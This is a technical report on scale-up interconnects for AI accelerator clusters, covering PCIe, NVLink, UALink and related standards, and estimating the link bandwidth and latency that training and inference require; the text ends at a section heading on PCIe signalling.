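# Scale-up networking standards for AI clusters: PCIe, CXL, XPU attach and the accelerator fabrics

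## What a scale-up network is

A scale-up network connects tens to thousands of AI accelerators so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). "XPU" is the industry's vendor-neutral term for such a chip. The network matters because large models do not fit on one chip. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academics and by engineers at Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, calculates that the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B alone need at least 13 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. Chips that share a model may have to exchange intermediate results hundreds of times for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, and they do no useful work while waiting for data.

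The same accelerators usually also connect to a scale-out network, normally Ethernet or InfiniBand, which joins many scale-up groups into a cluster. Each accelerator also needs a connection to an ordinary processor (CPU), which starts programs and supplies data. These connections follow different standards, some of which overlap.

### The links inside a rack

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, has all of these links. A block of data in the rack starts in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the GPU in the same package. Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM with a combined read and write bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, according to NVIDIA's current specification. Every link that leaves the package is much slower.

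The block may go to the processor. In most servers, the link to the processor is PCI Express (PCIe), the general standard for plugging devices into computers. A PCIe link consists of lanes, each with one serial connection in each direction, and an accelerator normally gets sixteen. Lane speed is measured in gigatransfers per second (GT/s). For PCIe, 1 GT/s is one billion raw bits per second in each direction. Lane speed rose from 2.5 GT/s in 2003 to 64 GT/s in 2022 (Das Sharma, 2022), and PCIe 7.0 has since doubled it to 128 GT/s. Sixteen lanes at 128 GT/s carry 2,048 gigabits, or 256 gigabytes, per second each way.

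The standard's owner advertises twice that, because it adds the two directions together. The PCIe 7.0 announcement in Signal Integrity Journal quotes 512 GB/s "bi-directionally", which is 256 GB/s each way. Makers of network adapters count only one direction, so an 800 Gb/s adapter moves 100 GB/s out and another 100 GB/s in. One PCIe 7.0 slot can therefore feed two such adapters at full speed, not the five that dividing 512 by 100 would suggest. To compare links fairly, this report uses one-way bandwidth, the data rate in a single direction, for every unlabelled link speed from here on.

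In the Vera Rubin rack, the GPUs connect to the CPU mainly through NVLink-C2C, an NVIDIA link that is faster than PCIe. NVIDIA's developer blog gives its bandwidth as 1.8 TB/s, "7x the bandwidth of PCIe Gen6". Converge Digest notes that a sixteen-lane PCIe 6.0 link reaches 256 GB/s only when both directions are counted, so the 1.8 TB/s must also be a two-way figure. That is 0.9 TB/s in each direction per CPU, and two GPUs share each CPU.

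If the block's destination is another GPU in the rack, it travels over NVLink, which is the scale-up network. NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s per GPU, again counting both directions, so 1.5 TB/s each way. Older material gives 3.6 TB/s. According to the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, NVIDIA lowered the figure in autumn 2026 and also cut the listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s.

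Each GPU connects to its 71 neighbours through switches rather than direct wires. A switch is a chip that takes in data at one port and forwards it to the port that leads to its destination. Its number of ports is called its radix. In the previous generation, Blackwell, each GPU has 18 links, one to each of 18 switch chips, and each switch chip has 72 links, one to each GPU (NVIDIA slides, 2025). Each switch therefore connects all 72 GPUs by itself, forming a network called a plane. A GPU can spread a large transfer over all 18 planes at once, at 50 GB/s each, and each piece crosses only one switch. Adding planes gives every GPU more bandwidth, but adding a 73rd GPU would require switches of higher radix or a second layer of switches.

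If the block has to leave the rack, it goes through a network adapter to the cluster network. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 4*, an unofficial community write-up, describes two 800 Gb/s adapters per GPU, attached to the processor over PCIe. NVIDIA's table lists 0.45 TB/s of bi-directional networking per GPU, or 225 GB/s one way, which is 15% of what the same GPU can send over NVLink. The adapter connects to Ethernet or InfiniBand switches, which link to the other racks. NVIDIA's largest standard configuration joins eight racks, with 576 GPUs in all, according to Converge Digest.

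### Scale-up against scale-out

Bandwidth is the most visible difference between the two kinds of network, but latency, the time before data arrives, matters as much. According to an estimate published in 2025 on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, a request from one accelerator to another through one switch and two 5-metre copper cables takes about 471 nanoseconds in a network built on UALink, an open scale-up standard. The cables account for 46 nanoseconds of that, the switch for 75, and the circuits at the ends of each link, which turn data into a serial signal and back, for 300. A purpose-built Ethernet switch would add about 25 nanoseconds to the total, and one that also had to serve the scale-out network would add about 125. These estimates were made before any UALink switch was on sale, but they show that a faster switch can remove only a small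 part of the latency.

Traffic on a scale-out network usually crosses several switches and shares links with other traffic, which it may have to queue behind. Software adds further delay. APNIC puts the delay in the tens of microseconds when a program has to set up each transfer before the adapter can carry it out.

Scale-out networks reach further, joining hundreds of thousands of GPUs across a whole data centre. Scale-up networks have mostly stayed within a few metres, because copper cables lose more signal per metre as the data rate rises. Xu and colleagues write that at 200 Gb/s per lane, a passive copper cable cannot span the usual distance between racks. Optical links can, but they cost more and fail more often.

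Scale-up groups also tolerate faults badly. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy et al., 2025) studied training jobs in which groups of 64 GPUs split every layer of a model among themselves, so one failed GPU stops its whole group. On a cluster of 32,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 32 failed GPUs. If each is in a different group, about 2,000 GPUs sit idle, or 6% of the cluster, which agrees with the paper's figure of 94% availability. The paper estimates that the loss of training throughput could be higher, at nearly 10%, and proposes letting a damaged group keep running with 62 or 63 GPUs. A scale-out network limits the effect of a failure better, because the groups it connects depend on one another less closely.

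A scale-up network can extend beyond a single server. NVIDIA's scale-up groups grew from eight GPUs in one server to 72 in a rack, and Google's Ironwood TPUs connect in groups of up to 9,216 chips. Vendors generally define a scale-up domain as the set of accelerators that can reach one another over one scale-up network (UALink calls it a pod). Xu and colleagues propose a stricter test based on performance. Under load, the network must connect enough accelerators for the job, give each one the bandwidth the job needs, and complete group operations fast enough. For the models they examine, that means hundreds of gigabytes per second per accelerator and completion times from a few microseconds to a few tens of microseconds. The test is awkward in one respect, because the same hardware can qualify as a scale-up domain for one model and not for another. It is still more useful than the membership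 definition, because a specification that allows 1,024 accelerators does not show that a network of that size performs well.

### Reading memory and sending messages

Most scale-up networks offer memory semantics, which means an accelerator can read, write or atomically update another device's memory by address. An atomic update is one that no other operation can interrupt. In the purest form, a program issues the same load or store instruction that it would use for its own memory. The hardware turns the instruction into a request to the remote memory, and no program on the remote device takes part. In message passing, by contrast, one program issues a send, another issues a matching receive, and the data moves once both are ready.

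Whether AI needs loads and stores is less clear than the marketing suggests. A load or store typically moves at most 256 bytes, while transfers between accelerators run from a few kilobytes to hundreds of megabytes. APNIC asks whether a lightweight form of bulk copying would serve as well, and answers that many small pieces let the receiving chip start work before the whole transfer has arrived. Google's ICI, the network inside its TPU clusters, is a large exception to the use of loads and stores. The compiler plans ICI's transfers, and Google's public descriptions include no general interface for reading another chip's memory. Xu and colleagues conclude that no single model suits all AI traffic, because loads, stores and atomic updates fit small synchronisation steps, while planned bulk transfers fit large blocks of numbers.

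A network can offer memory semantics without cache coherence. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and a copy becomes outdated when another processor changes the original. Cache coherence guarantees that processors do not use outdated copies. It adds traffic, because every write may have to cancel copies elsewhere. APNIC considers it unnecessary between accelerators, because in AI work several chips rarely modify the same data at the same time. It is more useful between a processor and an accelerator, and NVIDIA made NVLink-C2C coherent so that both chips can work in one shared memory.

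### The protocol layers

A remote read passes down through several protocol layers at the sender and up through them at the receiver. Xu and colleagues distinguish five layers. The transaction layer turns the accelerator's instruction into a request with an address and tracks it until the reply comes back. The transport layer handles ordering, congestion and the resending of lost data over the whole path from source to destination. The network layer handles addresses and routes. The data link layer, or link layer, moves data reliably across one cable, such as the one between an accelerator and a switch. The physical layer turns bits into electrical or optical signals.

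Scale-up designs simplify or remove the middle layers of this stack. When only one switch lies between any two accelerators, there is little routing to do and there are few places for congestion to build up. UALink identifies each accelerator in a pod by a flat 10-bit number instead of an internet-style address, which limits a pod to 1,024 accelerators. SUE, a Broadcom design that runs over Ethernet, has a light variant with no transport layer.

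Standards often share one layer and differ in the others. UALink's 200 Gb/s version reuses most of Ethernet's physical layer, so it can use Ethernet cables and connectors. But its link layer packs data differently, so an ordinary Ethernet switch cannot forward UALink traffic.

Much of a scale-up network's reliability comes from the link layer. Many of these links carry data in flits, fixed-size blocks that the link sends, checks and, if necessary, resends as a unit. In PCIe 6.0, for example, a flit is 256 bytes long, with 236 bytes for the payload and the rest for control, error checking and error correction.

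Link-level retry replaces damaged blocks by resending them. The sender keeps a copy of each block until the other end of the cable acknowledges it. If the receiver finds an error it cannot correct, it requests the block again, and the sender resends it across that one link without involving the accelerator where the data started. APNIC uses a typical Ethernet figure of one uncorrected bit error in 10^15 bits, or one error every 2.78 hours on a 100 Gb/s link. The 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack can together send 864 terabits per second, so at the same error rate their outgoing links would produce nearly one error per second. Since a load instruction cannot proceed without its data, any error that was not repaired could halt the program. The transport layer could also resend lost data, but each accelerator would then have to keep a copy of everything it had in flight across the network, about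 2.4 MB in APNIC's example.

Credit-based flow control prevents a different kind of loss, the overflow of a receiver's buffer. The receiver grants the sender credits that correspond to its free buffer space. Each transmission uses up credits, and when none are left, the sender stops until the receiver frees buffer space and returns more. On ordinary Ethernet, the receiver can instead send a pause signal when its buffer is nearly full, but it must keep space in reserve for data already on the cable. APNIC estimates that this takes twice as much buffer memory.

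### Four ways to divide a model

The traffic on these links depends on how engineers divide a model among accelerators. Much of it consists of collectives, which are communication steps that involve a whole group of accelerators. The most common is AllReduce, which adds up the data from every member of the group and returns the sum to all of them. It has two halves, ReduceScatter and AllGather, which programs also use separately. ReduceScatter leaves each member with one slice of the sum, and AllGather gives every member all the slices.

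In data parallelism, each group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and works on different examples. During training the copies must stay identical, so at every step the groups combine their gradients (the corrections each has computed for the model's weights) with an AllReduce, or with its two halves, ReduceScatter and AllGather. Copies that only answer users' requests do not need to synchronise weights.

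Pipeline parallelism gives each group, or stage, a run of consecutive layers. Each stage passes its results directly to the next, without a collective operation. The main inefficiency is "bubbles", periods when a stage is idle.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across accelerators. Each accelerator holds a slice of a layer's matrices and computes a partial result, and an AllReduce adds these results together. This happens in every layer, and the next calculation usually cannot begin until the AllReduce finishes, so engineers try to keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain. Some switches can do the addition themselves, which is called in-network reduction.

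Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, selects eight of 256 experts for each token. The experts are on different accelerators, so each accelerator must send different data to many of the others and later get results back, a pattern called All-to-All. The traffic tends to be uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others.

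Large jobs combine these methods. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with tensor groups of eight GPUs and 16 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model took up 128 GPUs, and data parallelism spread the work over more than 16,000. Arfeen and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to fill the scale-up domain with tensor parallelism, use as few pipeline stages as memory permits, and devote the remaining GPUs to more copies of the model. DeepSeek instead trained its V3 model with expert groups of 64 GPUs spread over eight servers, so part of the All-to-All traffic crossed the cluster network. Such training is possible without a scale-up domain as large as the expert group, but a domain of that size makes it faster and simpler.

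### Which standard does which job

The table sorts the standards by their main purpose. The entries for the accelerator networks follow the survey by Xu and colleagues. "XPU attach" has no row because it is the chipmaker Marvell's name for the chips that surround and serve an accelerator, not a standard.

| Standard | Who controls it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| PCI Express (PCIe) | PCI-SIG, an industry consortium | Attaching devices to processors |
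| Compute Express Link (CXL) | CXL Consortium | Sharing memory between processors and devices |
| NVLink | NVIDIA | Joining accelerators; the C2C version shares memory with the processor |
| Infinity Fabric | AMD | Joining accelerators; also links processors |
| ICI | Google | Joining accelerators |
| UALink | UALink Consortium | Joining accelerators |
| SUE and SUE-T | Broadcom, then the Open Compute Project | Joining accelerators: the upper layers, over Ethernet |
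| ESUN | Open Compute Project | Joining accelerators: the Ethernet layers underneath |
| TTPoE | Tesla | Joining accelerators: a transport layer over Ethernet |
| Unified Bus | UnifiedBus community, initially led by Huawei | Joining accelerators; also attaching other devices |
| ETH+ | ETH+ Consortium, co-led by Alibaba Cloud and a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute | Joining accelerators |
| EthLink | ByteDance | Joining accelerators |
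| ICN | T-Head, Alibaba's chip company | Joining accelerators |

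## What training and inference demand of the links

How fast a link must be depends on how much data a model sends at a time and how long its accelerators can afford to wait for it. Xu and colleagues estimate both from published model designs, using a standard approximation called the latency-bandwidth model. It gives the time T for one communication step, such as an AllReduce:

T ≈ r × α + D / B

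- r is the number of rounds, meaning exchanges that have to happen one after another.
- α is the fixed delay of each round, however little data it carries. It covers launching the operation, processing at both ends, switching and synchronisation.
- D is the number of bytes each accelerator sends, which depends on the algorithm as well as on the data.
- B is the effective bandwidth, the rate that remains after protocol overhead and competing traffic. It is lower than the figure on a specification sheet.

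D / B makes up nearly all of the time for large transfers, and r × α does for small ones. Training and prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the prompt, produce large transfers. Decoding, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time, produces many small ones.

### Large transfers: Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B represents each token internally as a list of 16,384 numbers. At two bytes per number, a batch of 8,192 tokens takes up 268.4 MB (8,192 × 16,384 × 2 bytes). With eight-way tensor parallelism, each of eight accelerators computes a partial version of this block, and an AllReduce must sum the eight versions.

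Accelerators commonly do this in a ring. Each accelerator divides its block into eight slices and passes one slice per round to its neighbour. In the first seven rounds, each accelerator adds its own numbers to the slice it receives, and ends up with one finished slice. In the next seven, the finished slices travel round the ring until every accelerator has all of them. Each accelerator sends 14 slices in total, which is 14/8 of the block, or 469.8 MB. For n accelerators the factor is 2(n − 1)/n. This never exceeds two, so a larger ring barely increases the bytes each accelerator sends, but it does add rounds.

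To finish an AllReduce in 2 milliseconds, each accelerator needs about 235 GB/s of effective bandwidth, and to finish in 1 millisecond it needs 470 GB/s. Xu and colleagues assume this allowance of 1 to 2 milliseconds rather than derive it, but a rough check suggests it is sensible. The model has 126 layers with two AllReduces each, so one pass over the batch needs 252 AllReduces, which take 0.25 to 0.5 seconds in total. At about two operations per parameter per token, the arithmetic for the same pass would occupy eight H100s for 2.1 seconds at 40% of their peak speed, so communication adds 12% to 24% to the arithmetic time. Over a 400 Gb/s network adapter, which carries 50 GB/s, each AllReduce would take 9.4 milliseconds and all 252 would take 2.4 seconds, longer than the arithmetic.

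An H100 or H200 has 450 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, slightly less than the tighter target requires. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) reports a measured link efficiency of 64% on H200s, which leaves about 288 GB/s. At that rate, the AllReduce takes 1.6 milliseconds.

Pipeline parallelism needs less bandwidth because each stage sends the 268.4 MB block to the next stage once, rather than twice in every layer. Sending it in the same 1 to 2 milliseconds takes 134 to 268 GB/s.

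### Small transfers: decoding

When the same model decodes for one user, the block shrinks to a single token of 32.8 KB. At 235 GB/s, sending the data for a ring AllReduce would take only a quarter of a microsecond, so fixed delays account for nearly all of the time.

Xu and colleagues assume a target of one new token every 10 to 25 milliseconds, with at most 10% of that time used for tensor-parallel communication. That leaves 1 to 2.5 milliseconds for 252 collectives, or 4 to 10 microseconds each. If every round took the 471 nanoseconds that APNIC estimates for a request through one UALink switch, the 14 rounds of an eight-way ring would take 6.6 microseconds before any software delay. Because this delay grows with the number of rounds and more bandwidth would hardly reduce it, communication libraries tend to use methods with fewer rounds for small transfers, even when those methods send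 more bytes.

### Expert parallelism: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts. If one accelerator dispatches 512 tokens at two bytes per number, and all the chosen experts are on other accelerators, it sends 512 × 8 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 58.7 MB, and receives about as much back. Moving the combined 117.4 MB in 0.5 to 1 millisecond takes 117 to 235 GB/s per accelerator, or 7.5 to 15 TB/s for a group of 64.

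This estimate by Xu and colleagues overstates the traffic because some experts will be on the same accelerator as the token. But it is an average, so it understates the load at hotspots created by popular experts. DeepSeek sends tokens out at one byte per number and returns only the results at two bytes, which cuts the total to 88 MB and the requirement to between 88 and 176 GB/s.

DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) calculates how network bandwidth limits decoding speed. It assumes that each device holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and that each token goes to nine experts, including one that every token uses. Sending the tokens out and back takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s, but 6.7 microseconds at the 900 GB/s of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Two half-batches alternate, one computing while the other communicates, so each of the 61 layers takes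 twice that time. The minimum time per token is therefore 14.76 milliseconds (67 tokens per second) on the slower network and 0.82 milliseconds (about 1,200 tokens per second) on the faster one.

The engineers describe the faster figure as purely theoretical, one reason being that their calculation includes only D / B and leaves out latency. The same paper reports that sending 64 bytes over NVLink inside a server takes 3.33 microseconds, timed from the processor. If each direction added that delay, the 6.7 microseconds would double and the limit would fall to about 600 tokens per second. Similar delays on InfiniBand would add only about 5% to the 121 microseconds, so an 18-fold gain in bandwidth would yield a speed-up closer to ninefold.

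### Software that needs less bandwidth

Engineers can change these requirements by designing the model and its software around the network they have. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 GPUs, an export version of the H100 with NVLink cut to 200 GB/s. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training and limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then carries it to the other GPUs there, so the slower network carries at most four copies of each token instead of eight. This method uses up to 20 of each GPU's computing units (streaming multiprocessors) for communication, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

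*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further than its predecessor in hiding communication behind computation. Its software splits the experts into small waves. While one wave computes, the tokens for the next wave arrive and the results of the previous one leave. On NVIDIA and Huawei accelerators, this made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the technique.

Communication can be hidden behind computation as long as it takes no longer than the computation. For the largest V4 model, sending a token to one expert and back moves 3 bytes for each number in the token's representation, while the expert performs 18,432 operations for each of those numbers. That is 6,144 operations per byte, so 1 GB/s of bandwidth is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. A B200 GPU would need 366 GB/s at its peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Computing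 at half the precision typically doubles the speed and therefore the bandwidth required.

DeepSeek concludes that hardware designers should aim for such a balance, since bandwidth beyond it brings diminishing returns. However, the calculation covers only data volume, so it is less useful for small batches, where fixed delays matter most.

### The size of the system and the size of the group

A training run can use thousands of accelerators without needing a scale-up domain of thousands. Xu and colleagues calculate two lower bounds on the number of accelerators in the whole system. The memory bound is the number of bytes a model needs divided by the usable memory of one accelerator, which they take to be 80% of its HBM. The compute bound is the total number of operations divided by the number one accelerator can complete in the time available.

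For inference, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take two bytes per parameter. Training takes about 16 bytes per parameter because the accelerators also store gradients and optimizer state. Training on 15.6 trillion tokens requires roughly six operations per parameter per token, a total of 3.8 × 10^25. Finishing in 60 days would take about 18,500 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000, so the estimate is the right order of magnitude.

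| Requirement for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Enough memory for the weights | 13 |
| One copy as Meta deployed it for inference | 16 |
| Enough memory for weights, gradients and optimizer records | 102 |
| One copy as Meta arranged it for training | 128 |
| Enough computing power to train in 60 days | 18,478 |

The GPUs that have to work closely together are those holding a single copy of the model. Meta's inference set-up used 16 GPUs per copy, in two pipeline stages with eight-way tensor parallelism in each. Its training set-up used 128 per copy, in 16 such stages. To reach the 60-day target, 145 of these training copies would run in parallel, on 18,560 GPUs.

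Even 16 and 128 are not strict minimums for a scale-up domain. Meta served the model from two eight-GPU servers, so only the eight-way tensor groups stayed on NVLink, and traffic between the two pipeline stages crossed the cluster network. Xu and colleagues set the requirement at 16 because a domain of that size can hold the whole copy. Multiplying group sizes in this way can be very misleading. For DeepSeek-V3's training, 16 pipeline stages times expert groups of 64 gives 1,024 GPUs, but DeepSeek trained the model on servers with eight GPUs each.

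### Why data parallelism can use the slower network

The copies of a model have to combine their gradients only once per training step, as Devraj and colleagues note. A rough calculation for the Llama arrangement shows that this exchange takes much less time than the computation in a step. Each of the 128 GPUs in a copy holds about 3.2 billion parameters, whose gradients take up 6.3 GB at two bytes each. An AllReduce among 145 copies sends nearly twice that, 12.6 GB per GPU, which takes about a quarter of a second at 50 GB/s. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the computation takes about 5.3 seconds, and much of the gradient exchange can run at the same time.

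With tensor parallelism, each GPU would transmit far more data, about 100 GB per step in the forward pass alone, and the next calculation usually has to wait for the transfer.

Software can further reduce the load on the cluster network with a hierarchical collective. The GPUs in each domain first add up their gradients over the fast links. The domains then exchange these sums over the slower network, and each domain distributes the result internally. Because more copies of the model can be added in other domains, the size of the scale-up domain does not limit the size of a training run.

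The size of the scale-up domain affects how efficiently training scales to more GPUs. Engineers cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely without harming the model's accuracy, so adding copies of the model leaves fewer sequences for each. Arfeen and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, simulated the training of a 480-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens per batch and 8,000 tokens per sequence, or about 2,000 sequences per batch. If each copy occupied 128 GPUs, as with Llama, a 32,000-GPU cluster would hold 250 copies with only eight sequences each, too few to keep 16 pipeline stages busy. A 32-GPU domain would allow 32-way tensor parallelism with four stages, which eight sequences would keep much busier.

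In the simulation, domain size made little difference on a cluster of 8,000 GPUs. On 32,000 GPUs, 32-GPU domains delivered about 28% more work than eight-GPU domains. Throughput per GPU was 87% and 68%, respectively, of its level on a 16,000-GPU cluster with 32-GPU domains. The simulator's predictions agreed well with real training runs, but those runs used only 8 to 512 H100s.

The gain must be weighed against the failures that idle a whole tensor group. The same researchers simulated 15 days on a large H100 cluster, using the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3. For 81% of that time, more than 0.1% of the GPUs were out of service, enough to cause the 6% loss already mentioned for 64-GPU groups.

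Gains also level off once a domain holds the groups that communicate most. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulated a DeepSeek model with 236 billion parameters, using a trace from 256 GPUs and expert groups of 32. Computation hid 53% of the communication with four-GPU domains, 79% with 32-GPU domains, which can hold a whole expert group, and 81% with 128-GPU domains. The simulation also raised the bandwidth of both networks at each step, 12-fold in total for scale-up and fourfold for scale-out, so it does not isolate the effect of domain size.

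### Racks against eight-GPU servers

The most informative measured comparison is *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, from a run on 22 May 2026 by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. It compares the 72-GPU GB200 rack with eight-GPU B200 servers. Both systems use the same generation of GPU, ran the same model with the same serving software, and used separate GPUs for prefill and decoding. Each GPU has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth within the rack or server, but traffic between B200 servers drops to 50 GB/s.

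The table shows the throughput of each GPU at different speeds of response.

| Tokens per second for each user | GB200 NVL72, tokens/s per GPU | B200, tokens/s per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 6,778 | 3,047 | 2.23 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.39 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.30 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |
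| 275 | 103 | 126 | 0.82 |

The advantage is large only in the middle of the speed range. SemiAnalysis says the model needs about 120 All-to-All exchanges for every token. In the middle range, the rack can spread the experts over 32 GPUs and hide those exchanges behind computation, while the B200 servers keep their expert groups to eight GPUs or fewer. At the fastest speeds listed, the rack also used groups of eight, so a larger domain added little. At the slowest, its best setting used groups of only four.

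The headline figure of 4.39 is somewhat uncertain because it applies at 125 tokens per second, and the rack's nearest listed measurements are at 91 and 164. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rack also costs 13% more per GPU-hour, so its largest advantage falls to 3.87 when measured by cost per token. No listed setting used an expert group larger than 32, so the test provides little evidence about the value of larger domains for this model.

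Other comparisons change more than domain size. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that the NVL72 rack reached 3.13 times the B200's peak throughput per GPU in runs from March and April 2026. This is weak evidence for large domains because only the rack ran prefill and decoding on separate GPUs, and its peak came from a decoding group of eight GPUs, which would fit into an ordinary server.

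NVIDIA's September 2025 results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, have a similar problem. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that the rack delivered nearly 50% more performance per GPU than an eight-GPU server on Llama 3.1 405B, but that prefill and decoding were again separated only on the rack. NVIDIA also advertises that NVLink gives up to 2.3 times the decoding throughput of off-the-shelf Ethernet, but that figure compares types of network rather than sizes of domain, and the results for one of the three models behind it were simulated.

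Clean comparisons for training are harder to find. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which reports experiments on servers with eight B300 GPUs each, warns against comparing its results directly with those from 72-GPU domains. Its servers had unusually fast InfiniBand, with one 800 Gb/s adapter per GPU, which can make methods that send data between servers look better than they would on slower networks.

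A large domain also helps only if the scheduling software takes its boundaries into account. When NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on GB200 racks, the software initially lacked information about which GPUs shared a rack. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that expert groups could silently spread over two racks, which pushed their traffic onto InfiniBand. The engineers had to make the software read each GPU's NVLink domain and place every expert group inside one rack.

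### The cost of waiting for the slowest GPU

The latency-bandwidth model assumes that all accelerators start a collective at the same moment. Devraj and colleagues at Cornell University tested that assumption on about 300,000 collectives. They fine-tuned four language models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on groups of four or eight A100, H100 or H200 GPUs and recorded every operation.

The GPUs' clocks were not synchronised, so the researchers could not compare starting times directly. Instead, they compared how long each GPU spent in the collective. A collective ends at nearly the same time on every GPU, so the GPU that spent the longest in it must have arrived first, and the one that spent the least time must have arrived last. The difference between the two durations is the time the first GPU waited for the last.

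GPUs reached the same collective hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, even though tensor parallelism gave them all the same work. In an eight-GPU domain, they spent nearly 40% of tensor-parallel communication time waiting. More bandwidth cannot remove this delay, because the data is not yet ready to send.

The researchers traced the chain of operations leading up to each collective and found that differences in matrix multiplication time accounted for 78% of the gap between the first and last GPUs. The slowest GPU changed from one collective to the next, so replacing a faulty one would not solve the problem. Locking all the GPUs to the same clock frequency reduced the waiting but did not eliminate it, and slowed training by up to 14%.

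The slowest GPU is likely to be later when more GPUs take part. Devraj and colleagues fitted a statistical model of these extremes to their measurements. In the model, the expected delay grows with the logarithm of the number of GPUs. When fitted to four GPUs, it predicted the variation in computing times across a 128-GPU job well. They then added the delay to a simulator to study domains larger than any they had measured. With the delay included, a simulated 72-GPU domain needed 3.3 times as much bandwidth per GPU as it did without the delay to keep communication at 12% of training-step time. Doubling the domain to 144 GPUs increased communication time by as much as doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 TB/s reduced it.

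This changes how a designer might divide a fixed amount of switch capacity. At 518 TB/s, the best domain size in the simulations fell from 96 GPUs to 56, with more bandwidth for each GPU. The result doesn't settle whether large domains are worthwhile, because the main simulations kept tensor groups at four GPUs and varied how many groups shared a domain, whereas the rack in SemiAnalysis' test gained by making the expert group larger. When the Cornell researchers widened the tensor groups to 16 GPUs, the delay did not change the best domain size at either 32 or 130 TB/s.

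## PCI Express: attaching accelerators to processors

PCIe is the usual connection between a processor and its accelerators, network adapters and drives. Some firms also use it to connect accelerators to one another, since the standard is open and several companies sell switches for it. PCIe suits this use less well because it was designed to connect one processor to its devices.

### A tree of addresses

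A PCIe system is a tree. The root complex is at the top and is the part of a processor that connects its cores and memory to the PCIe links. The devices are at the ends of the branches. Switches may sit in between, each with one port facing up towards the processor and several facing down. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes a common server layout in which several GPUs share a switch, each switch connects to a processor, and a separate link joins the processors.

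When the computer starts, its software explores the tree and numbers every device. It reads how much address space each device needs, assigns the device a range of memory addresses, and records in every switch which addresses lie below which port. A switch can then route a request by comparing the request's address with those ranges, and a program can reach a device by reading and writing the addresses assigned to it.

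PCIe sends requests in packets. The header gives the request type, the address, the length and the sender's ID, and any data follows. A read needs a reply, which PCIe calls a completion. An ordinary memory write is "posted", meaning the sender gets no reply and carries on.

A read of an accelerator's memory by a processor core goes as follows:

1. The root complex recognises that the address belongs to a PCIe device. It builds a read packet with a tag that will identify the reply.
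2. It checks that it has credits from the switch below. PCIe counts credits separately for writes, reads and completions, so a backlog of one kind cannot fill the buffers that the others need.
3. The link layer adds a sequence number and an error-detecting code, stores a copy for link-level retry and sends the packet out, spread over the lanes.
4. The switch checks the code. If it finds an error, the root complex resends that packet and everything it sent afterwards.
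5. The switch looks up the address and forwards the packet to the accelerator's port, where the same credit and error checks apply.
6. The accelerator reads its memory and returns the data in a completion. Switches route the completion by the number of the original sender, and the root complex uses the tag to match it to the waiting core.

The core waits for the whole round trip, so this is a poor way to move large amounts of data. If the trip takes 500 nanoseconds and the core fetches 64 bytes at a time, it receives 0.13 GB/s, a thousandth of what a sixteen-lane PCIe 6.0 link can carry. Accelerators therefore use direct memory access (DMA) engines for bulk copies. These circuits keep many requests in flight at once. With the same delay, about 250 outstanding reads of 256 bytes each would fill the link.

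### From one accelerator to another

Suppose accelerator A has a block of results that accelerator B needs, and both are below the same switch. Driver software has already mapped B's memory into the PCIe address space and given A the addresses. A's DMA engine reads the block from A's own memory and sends it as a series of writes to those addresses. The switch matches the addresses to the downstream port that leads to B and forwards the packets there, so the data never passes through the processor. A then writes a flag into B's memory to signal that the block is complete. PCIe normally keeps writes in order, so B cannot see the flag before the data has arrived.

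This peer-to-peer transfer depends on where the devices are and on security settings. If A and B are below different ports of the root complex, the packets have to go through the processor, and the standard does not require a root complex to forward them. On servers that run virtual machines, operators often make the switches send peer-to-peer traffic up to the root complex, where hardware checks whether each device may use the address. The data then takes a longer path and competes with other traffic for the upward link.

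### Four voltage levels, flits and light error correction

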